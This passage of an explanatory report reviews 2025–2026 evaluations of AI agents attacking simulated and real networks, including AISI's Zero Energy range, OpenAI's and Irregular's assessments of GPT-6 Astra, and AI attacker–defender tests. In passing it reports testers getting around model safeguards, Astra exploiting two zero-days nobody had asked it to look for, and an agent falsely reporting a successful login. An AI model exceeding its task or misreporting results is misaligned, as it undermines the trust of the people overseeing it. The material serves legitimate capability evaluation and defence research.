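Network size mattered less. Increasing the number of visible machines from about 7 to about 50 lowered every model's success rate by roughly ten percentage points. The uncertainty ranges for this effect include zero (for Kimi-K3, the range is from a fall of 26.6 points to a rise of 5.4). But the ranges are deliberately cautious, and every model did worse at each increase in size, so the effect is probably real. The time limit may explain part of the drop. In the largest networks, the typical run took close to an hour for every model except GPT-5.6-Luna, whose success rate still fell by a similar amount.

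Information made by far the biggest difference. Kimi-K3's success rate was 15.4% with just the entry address and goal, 20.1% with a map of the network added, and 55.7% with the list of flaws and the credentials added as well. An agent that can exploit most flaws it is told about may still have great trouble finding them. An outsider attacking Pellow would not normally have a list of the flaws, so the lower figures are closer to an intruder's position, even though the flaws are public.

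RangeBench's 1,148 ranges cover a narrow set of networks. Every chain is a straight line of three Linux machines, with no Windows domains (groups of computers under central account management) and no cloud accounts. The benchmark also leaves out ranges that the researchers' own agent couldn't finish, except possibly a few that a second model recovered. When that model, Kimi-K3, retried 150 rejected ranges with the same instructions, it completed 12.

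### Where agents get stuck

*Where Cyber Agents Struggle* (Lohrasbi, Mamun and colleagues, 2026) examines why agents stall on the way through a network, focusing on Windows domains. The National Research Council of Canada carried out the study for the country's AI safety institute. The researchers used Autonomous Adversary, a system that Mamun and colleagues had developed earlier. A model plans the attack, software runs its commands, and a second instance of the same model judges whether each stage has succeeded.

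The researchers tested six models: OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o-mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. One scenario began with few rights on an ordinary workstation and had nine stages. The other began with administrator rights on an intermediate server and had ten. For each scenario, the agent worked from a human expert's plan, from its own plan, or with full autonomy, which meant exploring the network before deciding what to do. Neither scenario had active defenders, and the paper does not mention any change to the models' safeguards.

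Five other AI models then read the complete record of each run and picked the main bottleneck. The bottlenecks were concentrated in obtaining credentials and moving to other machines, which segmentation and good password management are supposed to make difficult. In the second scenario, no agent reached the last three stages even with the expert's plan.

The type of mistake depended on who had made the plan. When agents followed the expert's plan in the first scenario, the judges most often blamed badly constructed commands, which they cited in 18 of 30 judgements. When agents made their own plans, the judges most often blamed unsupported assumptions, which they cited in 25 of 30. A typical error was assuming that one user's credentials would work for another. An agent at Pellow might try to log in as the administrator with the clerk's password, fail, and then try the same password with a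 different tool.

This kind of false variety was common. Among the four models compared most closely, the judges found no meaningful change of approach in 5 of 20 judgements on the first scenario when the agent had an expert's plan, 15 of 20 when it had its own plan, and 20 of 20 when it had full autonomy. In the second scenario, they found no meaningful change in any of the 20 judgements, even with the expert's plan. Claude Opus 4.5 was an exception in the first scenario. After failing to extract credentials from a machine, it switched to guessing passwords and completed the objective.

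The software around the models contributed to some of the failures. The judging instance sometimes marked an attack as successful just because a file had been created or a program had started, and the agent moved on without the access it needed. In 72% to 100% of judgements, depending on the setting, the checking step or the surrounding framework was named as a contributing cause. The same models might therefore perform better with better software, though Lohrasbi and colleagues did not test this.

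The study can't show how often each kind of failure occurs, because the researchers selected the best run for each combination of model, scenario and type of plan, and no human experts checked the AI judges' diagnoses. In the closest comparison, at least four of the five judges chose the same main cause in only 12 of the 23 runs. All six models are older than Mythos Preview, and newer ones may recover better from mistakes. Still, agents repeated failed assumptions even in their best runs, which matters because an intruder gains nothing by retrying the same failed approach.

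### What the missing defenders mean

AISI acknowledged limits to what The Last Ones could show. The range had no active defenders and lacked defensive tools that real networks often have. Actions that would set off alarms also didn't lower the agent's score.

AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could, at a minimum, attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once given network access. AISI said it could not be sure how the model would do against well-defended ones. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that evaluators should go beyond capture-the-flag tasks and passive targets to include active defenders.

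Agents do well on other undefended ranges too. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), an AI agent succeeded in two exercises when nobody opposed it. One simulated a technology company's network. In the better of two sessions on that network, the agent took just over four hours to gain full control of 11 of the 13 machines it discovered. Both exercises modelled networks that an intruder had already breached, so they also did not test whether the agent could get in.

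Sceptical coverage of the April results emphasised the failures. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* noted that Mythos Preview had solved the range in "only three out of 10" attempts. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* called the model less effective at complex attacks and concluded that it "can't reliably execute autonomous attacks on hardened networks".

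The first point fairly described reliability, but an attacker who could make three independent attempts unnoticed would have about a 66% chance of completing at least one attack. The conclusion about hardened networks went further than AISI's evidence, because AISI had not tested the model on such a network and so could not show whether it would succeed or fail there.

Later results weakened the case that AI agents could not sustain a long attack. Within weeks, the newer Mythos Preview had finished six of ten runs on The Last Ones and completed Cooling Tower. The security firm Irregular also changed its assessment. Its *CyScenarioBench* said models often did well on individual tasks but failed when they had to put them in sequence or recover from their own errors. Its later *Introducing SOLVE+* says models "can now chain those tasks into full operations". By December 2026, GPT-6 Astra and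 GPT-6.2 Astra had completed AISI's harder range with their safeguards off, so the claim about hardened networks no longer described the best models.

The objection about defenders still applies to the May results, because AISI got them on the same two undefended ranges. A higher finishing rate on The Last Ones can't show whether an agent would reach the database before being noticed.

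## The test on a hardened network: Zero Energy

Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and, unlike it, no planted route. Neither range has active defenders. AISI published the first Zero Energy results on 1 December 2026. They are probably the best laboratory evidence so far that an AI agent can take over a well-configured network on its own. But because of an error in the set-up, they are much weaker evidence on whether an agent could have got in from outside.

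### The network and the goal

The range simulates the network of a fictional company that carries out sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with help from the US security firm SpecterOps, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The NCSC reviewed the design and found no complete route to the goal, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. Diario TI relies on another outlet's summary for the NCSC's finding.

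"Hardened" here describes how the whole network is configured. According to Help Net Security, the company has three Active Directory forests, for corporate, management, and research and development. Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions across an organisation's Windows computers. A forest is a self-contained set of those accounts and computers, and an administrator of one forest has no power over another unless somebody grants it. If Pellow Tiles had a laboratory for new glazes with its own forest, the office administrator's password would not open the laboratory's files.

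Other controls protect credentials and internal traffic. Administrators do their most sensitive work on a dedicated workstation, so a malicious email attachment on an everyday computer is less likely to capture their passwords. Machines sign the messages they exchange, so that the receiver can detect tampering, or encrypt them, so that an eavesdropper can't read them. Staff use single sign-on, one central login for many services, which leaves fewer passwords to steal. Endpoint protection software looks for malicious programs and behaviour on individual machines. Several of these controls make it harder to obtain credentials and move between machines, the steps where Lohrasbi and colleagues found that older agents got stuck.

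AISI did not deliberately put any weaknesses in the network, so an agent's search might lead nowhere. The network may still have had a route that its builders did not know about. An agent may also guess that a test has a solution and keep trying for longer than an intruder with easier targets elsewhere would.

The agent starts on a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, with standard security tools and a network connection but no login credentials. AISI states the goal but gives no hints. The agent has to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research domain by recovering the password hash of the built-in administrator account. A hash is a fixed-length code that a computer calculates from a password and stores in its place. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* describes this hash as a reusable credential, so the agent does not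 need to work out the password.

Marking is simple, because the agent either supplies the correct hash or fails. Like the flag in a capture-the-flag task, the hash is too long to guess. But the network has no planned route, so AISI has no steps to count, and a failed run doesn't show how close the agent came.

### The results

AISI tested three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards off, including a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, which it tested from 10 to 13 November. AISI gave the agents no internet access and monitored them separately to keep them within the test. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that its July 2026 tests had been more permissive, with access to the open internet.

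| Model | Runs that reached the goal | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run ended early because of an infrastructure problem. Press reports of the result do not give the number of attempts for GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from July 2026.

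Headlines focused on GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* gives only that time, but the model's median run took almost three times as long. The difference would matter to a defender. If an intruder entered Pellow's network at 6 p.m. on a Friday, the fastest run would end before midnight and the median run at about 9:30 on Saturday morning. GPT-6 Astra's median run would last until Sunday lunchtime.

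The token budget affected this result too. GPT-6.2 Astra used a median of 73.1 million tokens, well above the 50 million that AISI allowed on its expert capture-the-flag tasks in April. With that limit, at least half of the model's runs would have stopped before reaching the goal, and AISI might have reported that the model was unreliable rather than that it never failed. At the public prices AISI used, a hundred median runs would cost $16,800, which would probably not deter an attacker who had an unrestricted model of this kind.

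For 12 successes in 12 runs, the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 74% to 100%. For GPT-6 Astra's 11 in 11, it starts at about 72%, or about 62% if the interrupted run counts as a failure. Even the lowest of these limits is about twice the 30% of runs that the first version of Mythos Preview finished on The Last Ones.

It is hard to say how weak GPT-5.6 Sol is without knowing how many attempts it made. After 12 failures in 12 attempts, its true success rate could be as high as about 26%, and after three failures in three, as high as 71%. The number of attempts has little effect on the ranking, though. If GPT-5.6 Sol had made only two attempts and were as good as GPT-6.2 Astra, both failures in their 14 combined runs would be Sol's by chance only once in 91 times.

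All these intervals measure only how much results vary by chance between runs on one network. If Zero Energy has a single serious hole, a model that can find it will tend to find it in every run, so 12 successes there are not equivalent to successes on 12 different networks. The test gives a sample of only one for estimating what share of hardened networks GPT-6.2 Astra could take over, and the exact interval for one success in one attempt runs from 2.5% to 100%.

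### How the models worked

AISI observed behaviour it had not seen on its earlier ranges. The agents formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and combined what they learned from different systems. They also built new tools and repaired broken ones. Their research drew on network protocols (the rules machines use to exchange messages), the inner workings of operating systems, and cryptography. AISI described it as "original and experimental security research", according to The Straits Times.

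The agents in Lohrasbi and colleagues' study behaved quite differently, often retrying the same false assumption with a different tool. An agent that designs an experiment can discover that its assumption is wrong and drop it. On a network without a planted route, that ability is likely to matter more than knowing many published flaws.

Some of the change may come from the test rather than the models. An agent on The Last Ones could follow known kinds of weakness from one machine to the next, so it had less reason to invent anything. Mythos Preview might also have done original research on a harder network. The published results for Zero Energy cover only OpenAI's models, though AISI says it plans to test models from other companies. The results therefore don't show whether the two Astra models are much better than Mythos Preview at finding routes through a network, as Infosecurity Magazine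 concluded. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are better evidence of progress because AISI tested that model on Zero Energy too.

AISI said the results support OpenAI's judgement that both Astra models reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability, one level above its rating for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model meets OpenAI's definition of Critical if, without human help, it can find zero-days (vulnerabilities unknown to those who could fix them) in many hardened, real-world critical systems and write working exploits for them. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a high-level goal.

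Zero Energy is relevant mainly to the second way. The network was hardened, AISI gave the models only a goal, and they devised new techniques. It is harder to establish that the attack was "end-to-end", because the models did not have to complete the first part that AISI had planned.

### The router error and the question of getting in

AISI had intended the agents to start outside the protected part of the network and to compromise the company's external hosts, the machines on its outer edge, before they could reach the internal servers. But the range's router, the device that directs traffic between networks, was misconfigured and let through traffic from an agent that appeared to come from inside the range. An agent could therefore reach protected internal services directly from its starting machine. It could also reach the domain controllers, the servers that check logins and hold the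 account records.

AISI's review of the range had missed the error, according to Diario TI. Mathur quotes AISI's conclusion that the models had begun "from a position of assumed compromise", although they still had no login credentials. The equivalent at Pellow would be an outer firewall that accepted anyone who claimed to be connecting from the office. An intruder would not have the database password but could contact the database server, which the firewall should have prevented.

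The claim in Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that the model "broke in on the first try" is therefore misleading. No run required a model to get past the outer machines. Suppose two models always succeed once they can reach the internal servers, but one has a 10% chance of getting that far and the other has a 90% chance. On the range that AISI meant to build, the first would complete about one run in ten and the second about nine in ten. Both would complete all 12 runs on the faulty range, so the result can't distinguish between them.

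One could reasonably give the models more credit. AISI created the router error by accident, but it was still a vulnerability, and real companies misconfigure their routers too. AISI gave the agents no hints, so any agent that used the error had to find it first. In a sense, such an agent got through a network barrier by itself.

But this is evidence about only one kind of mistake on one router. A correctly configured router would have rejected the false traffic, and the agents would have had to attack the external hosts. AISI had hardened those hosts, but the runs didn't show how well. The error doesn't seem to have made the range easy, since GPT-5.6 Sol presumably faced the same router and failed every time, though it may not have noticed the error.

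The error may also have shortened the route inside the network. AISI had separated the company's accounts into three forests, and an intruder would normally have to work through several machines to reach the research domain. If the agents could contact that domain's controllers from the start, they may have needed less lateral movement than AISI had planned. Their success is still strong evidence that they can get from no credentials to administrator rights in a hardened Windows network they can already reach, but weaker evidence that they can cross well-built internal barriers.

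Getting in should be tested separately, because most of an organisation's defences against outsiders are there. The NCSC's annual report for the year to August 2026 found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began with attackers exploiting public-facing applications, sending phishing messages, misusing valid accounts or exploiting remote services, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. Zero Energy has no real staff for an agent to deceive, and the agents had no stolen accounts. The external hosts might have tested whether agents could exploit exposed systems, but the router error let the agents skip them.

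AISI plans to strengthen the network's isolation in the next version and to test agents starting both outside and inside the network. If GPT-6.2 Astra still succeeded from outside, that would be much stronger evidence that it can defeat a hardened company's outer defences. If it failed, AISI would at least know that the difficulty was getting in, because it already has the results from inside.

### Other conditions that made the test easier or harder

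The Zero Energy test used models without the restrictions that OpenAI puts on the public versions. OpenAI told The Guardian that the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra has stricter limits and that users need separate verification for its cyber functions, according to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*. An ordinary customer might get nothing useful from the public version, or might get around its safeguards, as AISI's researchers did with an earlier version of the safeguards on GPT-5.5.

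The absence of active defenders is at least as important. Endpoint protection was running, which made this a harder test than The Last Ones, and the models still reached the goal. But no person or AI system was there to investigate an alert, disconnect a machine or change a password. The models could run experiments for 15 or 40 hours, and each failed experiment used up only time and tokens. On a real network, a security team might notice a series of strange connections to a domain controller and shut the intruder out within the first hour.

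AISI also had to turn off a group of Windows protections that includes Credential Guard, because they didn't work well in a network of virtual machines running inside other virtual machines. Credential Guard keeps certain login secrets in an isolated part of a computer's memory, where even an intruder with high privileges has difficulty reading them. This is a serious omission in a test whose goal is to obtain a credential, although Credential Guard protects only some of the places where Windows keeps such secrets. Nobody knows how much it would have slowed the models down, but the effect may not have been small. In Wang and colleagues' experiment with exploits, models lost most of their successes when the researchers turned standard protections back on, though both the protections and the attacks were of a different kind.

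The machines had only the security updates available before September 2026, so their software was at least two months out of date when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra. Some of the flaws the models used may have had fixes by then. Many companies also take months to install updates, but the result can't show how the models would do against a company that follows the NCSC's advice to patch exposed systems within hours.

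The network was small and entirely on the company's own premises. AISI acknowledged that this is unusual, since most organisations use cloud services to manage logins and much of their security. A model that is good at attacking Active Directory might be better or worse at attacking a cloud login service. A real company also has more machines to search, but it has forgotten servers, old software and staff who reuse passwords, any of which could give an intruder an easier route than those available on Zero Energy.

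The goal was also narrow, since an agent only had to recover the administrator's hash. An intruder with that hash could probably open most of the research domain's files, so the result matters for data security. But the agents did not have to identify valuable files or get them past outbound restrictions, and with the internet off, they could not have sent anything outside.

### A lower bound on what?

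AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". Better software around the models, bigger budgets or a human guiding the agent could all improve performance, and the new behaviour led AISI to believe that the models can do more than it has reported. Another reason to expect this is that the agents had no internet access, while an attacker's agent could look up documentation and download tools. Because GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run, any improvement on its result could show up only as a faster or cheaper run, or on a harder network.

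The phrase is reasonable as a description of the models' skill, because they did at least this much under conditions that were not the best possible for them. It is wrong as a lower bound on how often they would succeed against real hardened companies. The router error, the disabled Windows protections and the lack of a security team all made success more likely than it would be at a company without those gaps, where the real success rate could be well below 74%.

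According to Mathur, AISI listed barriers that a real attacker would still face, including the models' safeguards, the need to gain initial access, and the need to avoid or outpace any team watching the network. Mathur doubts that these barriers would meaningfully stop an attack, but the experiment does not directly support that doubt because AISI removed or bypassed all of them.

AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would complete the range, according to Engadget, but the Astra models completed it the first time AISI used it. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," said Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive. CursDeGuvernare reports that AISI kept raising its forecasts of cyber capability during 2026 and that progress still exceeded them.

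The failed forecast is significant evidence because the specialists who made it had spent five months securing the network, knew its defences in detail and had no obvious reason to exaggerate them. But they made their forecast for a range where an agent would have to get through the external hosts first, and the models solved a range where it did not. Part of AISI's mistake was therefore about its router rather than about AI. The forecast might also have failed on the intended range, particularly since two models succeeded so consistently, but no run can confirm that.

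The comparison with April is less affected by this problem. Before April, no publicly released model had finished The Last Ones, with its planted route and weak defences. GPT-6 Astra came out five months later and completed every uninterrupted run on a network that, even with the shortcut, was much harder in most respects. AISI called the rate of progress since April "striking". That progress is hard to quantify because the two ranges have different goals and Zero Energy has no steps to count.

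### What the NCSC concluded about UK networks

In a post published alongside AISI's results, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, called them "a significant step up in cyber-capability". Based on the security practices the NCSC commonly sees, he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some UK company networks on their own. He noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

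According to Infosecurity Magazine, Haigh said the test was not proof that AI "can reliably compromise any hardened organization today", or evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. Diario TI reports his view that such attacks would be detectable, though detection helps only if the defenders react in time.

These positions are consistent. A model might take over a poorly maintained network that nobody watches and still fail against a bank with security staff on duty overnight. Haigh's claim is about "some share" of networks, and he gave no figure. His claim is an expert judgement based on AISI's result and the NCSC's knowledge of British organisations. Estimating the share would require testing the models on a sample of real company networks, which neither AISI nor the NCSC reported doing.

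The NCSC had described the state of those networks a month earlier. At the launch of its annual report on 3 November, its chief executive, Richard Horne, criticised organisations for using systems their makers no longer supported, postponing upgrades and giving people more access than they needed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*. He also said that many had failed to set up monitoring. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks in the year to August 2026 and gave support in 337 cases, of which 80 were nationally significant. Organisations that report attacks may have weaker security than average, so the NCSC's experience could make UK networks as a whole seem less secure than they are.

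Still, the weaknesses Horne described fill part of the gap left by the router error. Zero Energy can't show whether a model would get through a well-maintained outer edge, but many organisations don't have one. If Pellow had left an old, unsupported server open to the internet, an agent might get in with a published exploit. Luo and colleagues tested older models on servers with known flaws, and their results are evidence that agents can do this. Once inside, the agent would be in roughly the position from which the Astra models succeeded, probably facing weaker controls. This argument combines two separate experiments and assumes nobody intervenes, but it makes Haigh's "perhaps likely" a reasonable judgement for badly maintained networks.

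Haigh advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, partly because he expects models that anyone can download to reach a similar level during 2027. He also advised them to replace or disconnect internet-facing systems that they can't patch or monitor, and to assume until then that an intruder may already be inside. His other recommendations included using passkeys (logins tied to a device, which are hard to steal by phishing), protecting administrator accounts, keeping tested backups and rehearsing the response to an attack.

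As Haigh acknowledged, none of this advice is new, and Zero Energy tested only some of it. The simulated company already protected its administrators' accounts with a dedicated workstation, but the models still obtained an administrator's credential. The range had no continuous monitoring and no staff ready to isolate a compromised machine. These defenses might have made the biggest difference, since the median successful run lasted more than 15 hours.

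## Tests on hardened software, live networks and defended networks

On 1 September 2026, three months before AISI published the Zero Energy results, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity, a level no earlier OpenAI model had reached. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". The security firm Irregular tested the same model with OpenAI's cooperation and seemed to reach the opposite conclusion, reporting in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the abilities it observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

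### OpenAI's case for the Critical rating

A model can receive this rating for finding and exploiting zero-days in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or for devising and carrying out a complete new attack on hardened targets. On 7 August, OpenAI had said only that it could not rule out this rating. The plain-language explanation in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, mainly describes the ability to find and exploit flaws.

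Most of the evidence in OpenAI's announcement is about that ability too. One test was *ExploitBench* (2026), a benchmark from May in which agents write exploits for known flaws in V8, the Chrome engine that ExploitGym also covers. The agents have the engine's source code and earn credit for each step towards a full exploit. Claude Mythos Preview did far better than the other models first tested, and nearly always got past a step where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 tended to stall. Astra scored 100% four months later.

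OpenAI worried that some of these flaws had appeared in Astra's training data, so it built a second set from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on this set and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11.5%, according to the security vendor Penligent, which repeats figures from OpenAI's launch materials. Sol had scored 78.5% on the original benchmark.

Both models did far worse on the newer flaws. They may have memorized some of the old ones, or the new ones may be harder. The scores may also measure different things, because OpenAI describes the newer result as how often the model ran its own code, which leaves out partial progress. Memorization probably doesn't explain Astra's lead over Sol, though, because Astra scored about 1.3 times as much as Sol on the old flaws and 3.4 times as much on the new ones. During the test, Astra also found and used two zero-days that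 nobody had asked it to look for.

OpenAI's strongest evidence came from tests that security experts ran on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, Astra found previously unknown flaws and combined them so that opening a single file let it run commands on the computer. The attack escaped the browser's sandbox, which is meant to prevent this. In the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's rights to complete control.

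Members of the public could not simply repeat this. The experts tested Astra without its production safeguards, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, which quotes OpenAI. The benchmark scores came from a version with the wider access that OpenAI plans to give defenders. In OpenAI's own test of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. Classifiers add further protection in the public version, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

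The browser and operating system results are hard to dismiss, but OpenAI's definition of Critical requires success against "many" systems, and the announcement describes only one browser and one operating system. It doesn't name them or report how many attempts Astra needed or how much the experts steered it. It also describes no attack on a whole network, so it gives little support for the other route to a Critical rating. AISI's Zero Energy result later provided some support for that route.

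### Whether Irregular disagreed

Irregular compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on three sets of tests. FrontierCyber has 226 challenges on current, off-the-shelf software and devices with no planted flaws. CyScenarioBench tests long, multi-stage attacks, and the Atomic Challenges test narrower skills. Irregular does not say whether the models' safeguards were on.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
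|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 63% | 14% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 30% | 15% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 39% | 17% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | None solved | None solved |
| CyScenarioBench | 59% | 27% |
| Atomic: network attack simulation | 100% | 94% |
| Atomic: vulnerability research and exploitation | 100% | 85% |
| Atomic: evasion | 52% | 51% |

In total, Astra solved 86 of the FrontierCyber challenges and Sol solved 34. The difficulty levels, which Irregular assigned in advance, did not perfectly predict the results, since both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones.

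One of Astra's discoveries was a zero-day in a widely used open-source database system. Anyone who could connect to a vulnerable server could exploit the flaw to run commands there and read any data available to the database program. If Pellow Tiles used this system, the database's own logins might not protect the company's customer records. Segmentation would still give them some protection, because few machines can connect to the database.

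Astra also broke into the engine that runs web-page code in a common browser, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox. Irregular notes that a real attack would also need a way out of the sandbox. OpenAI reports that Astra found one in a separate OpenAI test.

Most of the remaining conflict probably comes from how OpenAI and Irregular use the word "hardened". OpenAI uses it for the browser and operating system that Astra broke into. Irregular writes "fully hardened" without defining the phrase or the targets it covers, though it may mean the Elite challenges that no model solved. A system can have strong protections without having every protection available. OpenAI's experts could also concentrate on two targets, while Irregular ran a fixed set of challenges, and a model that fails on one set of targets can still succeed on another.

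Irregular and OpenAI would disagree about the facts if Irregular had tested Astra on an equally well-protected browser or operating system and seen it fail. In its published results, Irregular doesn't say whether this happened. Until Irregular identifies its fully hardened targets, its sentence is best read as a limit on what Astra did in its tests, and OpenAI's rating as a claim that Astra can sometimes do more.

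Both companies have a commercial interest in how people read these results. OpenAI sells Astra, and a Critical rating helps advertise the model's power, although it also led OpenAI to delay parts of the release and restrict access. Irregular's business is testing models for their developers, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, whose "commitment to testing and security" it praises. Outsiders can't yet check either company's most striking claims, because publishing the details of unpatched flaws would put users at risk.

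For defended networks, the evasion score matters most. Astra averaged 100% on simulated network attacks but only 52% on evasion, barely more than Sol. It solved 20 of the 22 Atomic Challenges at least once. The two it never solved must both be evasion tasks, because it averaged 100% in the other two categories. Irregular doesn't describe these tasks, so 52% isn't an estimate of Astra's chance of getting past a security team. The score does suggest that the ability to hide an attack had not improved along with the ability to carry one out.

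### Agents and professionals on a university network

FrontierCyber uses real products, but a real network also has users, forgotten machines and thousands of settings that weren't chosen for a test. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents and human professionals on a large university's computer science networks. The researchers were from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon University and the security firm Gray Swan AI. The networks had about 8,000 machines in 12 subnets, of which seven were open to the internet and five required a VPN.

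Ten professionals each received $2,000 and agreed to spend at least ten hours looking for flaws. They had accounts with a student's access rights, so they did not have to break in as outsiders. The researchers built an agent system called ARTEMIS, in which one model supervises a changing group of others and a separate component checks their findings. They ran it for 16 hours but counted only the first ten hours. The models were the ordinary commercial versions.

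Each valid finding earned points for technical difficulty and for seriousness, with a critical flaw worth eight points for seriousness and a low-severity one worth two. Participants lost points for confirming a flaw without exploiting it. These are the results for the top three, the other version of ARTEMIS and the best of the existing agent systems:

| Rank of 15 | Participant | Reports submitted | Valid | Score |
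|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| 3 | Professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |

ARTEMIS's second place doesn't depend much on the scoring formula. ARTEMIS would have come second if scored only on seriousness, and third if scored only on difficulty. But ten people on one network are too few to show that ARTEMIS is better than 90% of professionals, and Lin and colleagues say their sample was too small for proper statistical tests.

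The study's abstract mentions ARTEMIS's second place and a cost of $18 an hour, but these belong to different versions. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, about the same as the $60 the researchers give for a professional. The $18 version, which used only GPT-5, came seventh. An organisation choosing between the two versions would have to weigh the cheaper one's valid findings against the time spent checking its false ones.

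Nearly half of that version's reports were false, while eight of the ten professionals submitted no false reports. In one case, ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with a default password when the server had only sent it back to the login page. False findings damage a tester's credibility, but they mostly waste an intruder's time, unless acting on them triggers an alarm.

The software around the model made a large difference. GPT-5 scored 53.2 in ARTEMIS, 38.6 in OpenAI's Codex and 19.4 in another existing system. ARTEMIS gave it no clear advantage on the Cybench puzzles, so good organisation seems to help more on a large network than on a single puzzle. The software also affected refusals. A Claude model refused the task in Claude Code but did it in ARTEMIS.

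ARTEMIS also had trouble with tasks that required a graphical interface. Eight of the ten professionals used one to reach a serious flaw that ARTEMIS missed. But ARTEMIS exploited an old server that the humans gave up on because their browsers refused to load its page. When the researchers gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each of them at least once. As in Jiang and colleagues' tests on simulated networks, finding flaws seems to have been harder than exploiting them.

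This is good evidence that by late 2025 agents could find serious flaws in a real network that nobody had prepared for them. It is weaker evidence about intrusions, because participants scored points for individual flaws and did not have to reach particular data. Every professional found at least one flaw that gave high-level control of a machine, so the network was far from impenetrable. The university's IT staff also knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. OpenAI helped fund the study with an unrestricted gift, and the researchers were evaluating a system they had built.

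The result can be very different when an agent has to work through a network stage by stage. In another test from the same period, Tung, Shi and colleagues (2026, *AEGIS*) ran two existing agent systems with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a 46-machine network from a Singaporean military exercise. In three attempts each, one system never got into a machine, while the other got in every time but kept losing its connection. Neither reached lateral movement. Technical problems ended the runs after two to five and a half hours, so the agents might have got further with more time.

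All the models in these two studies are older than Claude Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and the Astra models. The ARTEMIS ranking is therefore a poor guide to how current agents compare with professionals, and probably understates the agents' ability.

### The same attacker with and without a defender

The university's staff did not intervene, and most laboratory networks have no staff. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* tested an attacker based on Claude Opus 4.6 against several simulated networks, first unopposed and then against an AI defender. The defender was either Claude Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model that an organisation can run on its own computers. The paper reports no change to the models' safeguards.

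Two of the networks, with 6 and 30 machines, had hidden flags, and each session lasted an hour. The other two were more complex. One was the company network mentioned earlier, and the other was a military exercise with a healthcare provider and a government agency. On these, the researchers counted the machines the attacker gained full control of, and the defender had a 30-minute head start, a description of the network and the administrators' passwords.

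| Network | No defender | Claude Opus 4.6 defending | alias2-mini defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | 6 of 6 flags | 0 | 0 |
| 30 machines | 20 of 30 flags | 0 | 0 |
| Company | 11 machines in 4 h 11 min | 6 machines in 12 h 9 min | 11 machines in 4 h 45 min |
| Military exercise | 16 machines in about 48 h | 0 machines in 6 h 53 min | 0 machines in 4 h 39 min |

The zeros in the first two rows come from runs in which defenders controlled every machine. A defender on only one machine was much less effective. On the network of 30, the attacker still captured 18 to 21 flags because it could go around the protected machine.

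Those zeros are less impressive than they look because, on the network of 30, the defenders' new firewall rules made every server unreachable. This stopped the attacker, but it would also have locked out customers and staff. A fairer test would also measure how much of the organisation's normal work could continue.

On the company network, the Opus defender changed passwords and blocked the attacker's address, and the attack took nearly three times as long. But the defender left the factory-set password on the monitoring system. The attacker logged in there, found a record of the defender's password changes and used one of the new passwords to take over the network's accounts. The defender may not have caused the fall from 11 machines to 6, since an earlier unopposed session also ended with 6, partly because some machines crashed. The delay is better evidence that the defender helped, though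 it comes from a single run.

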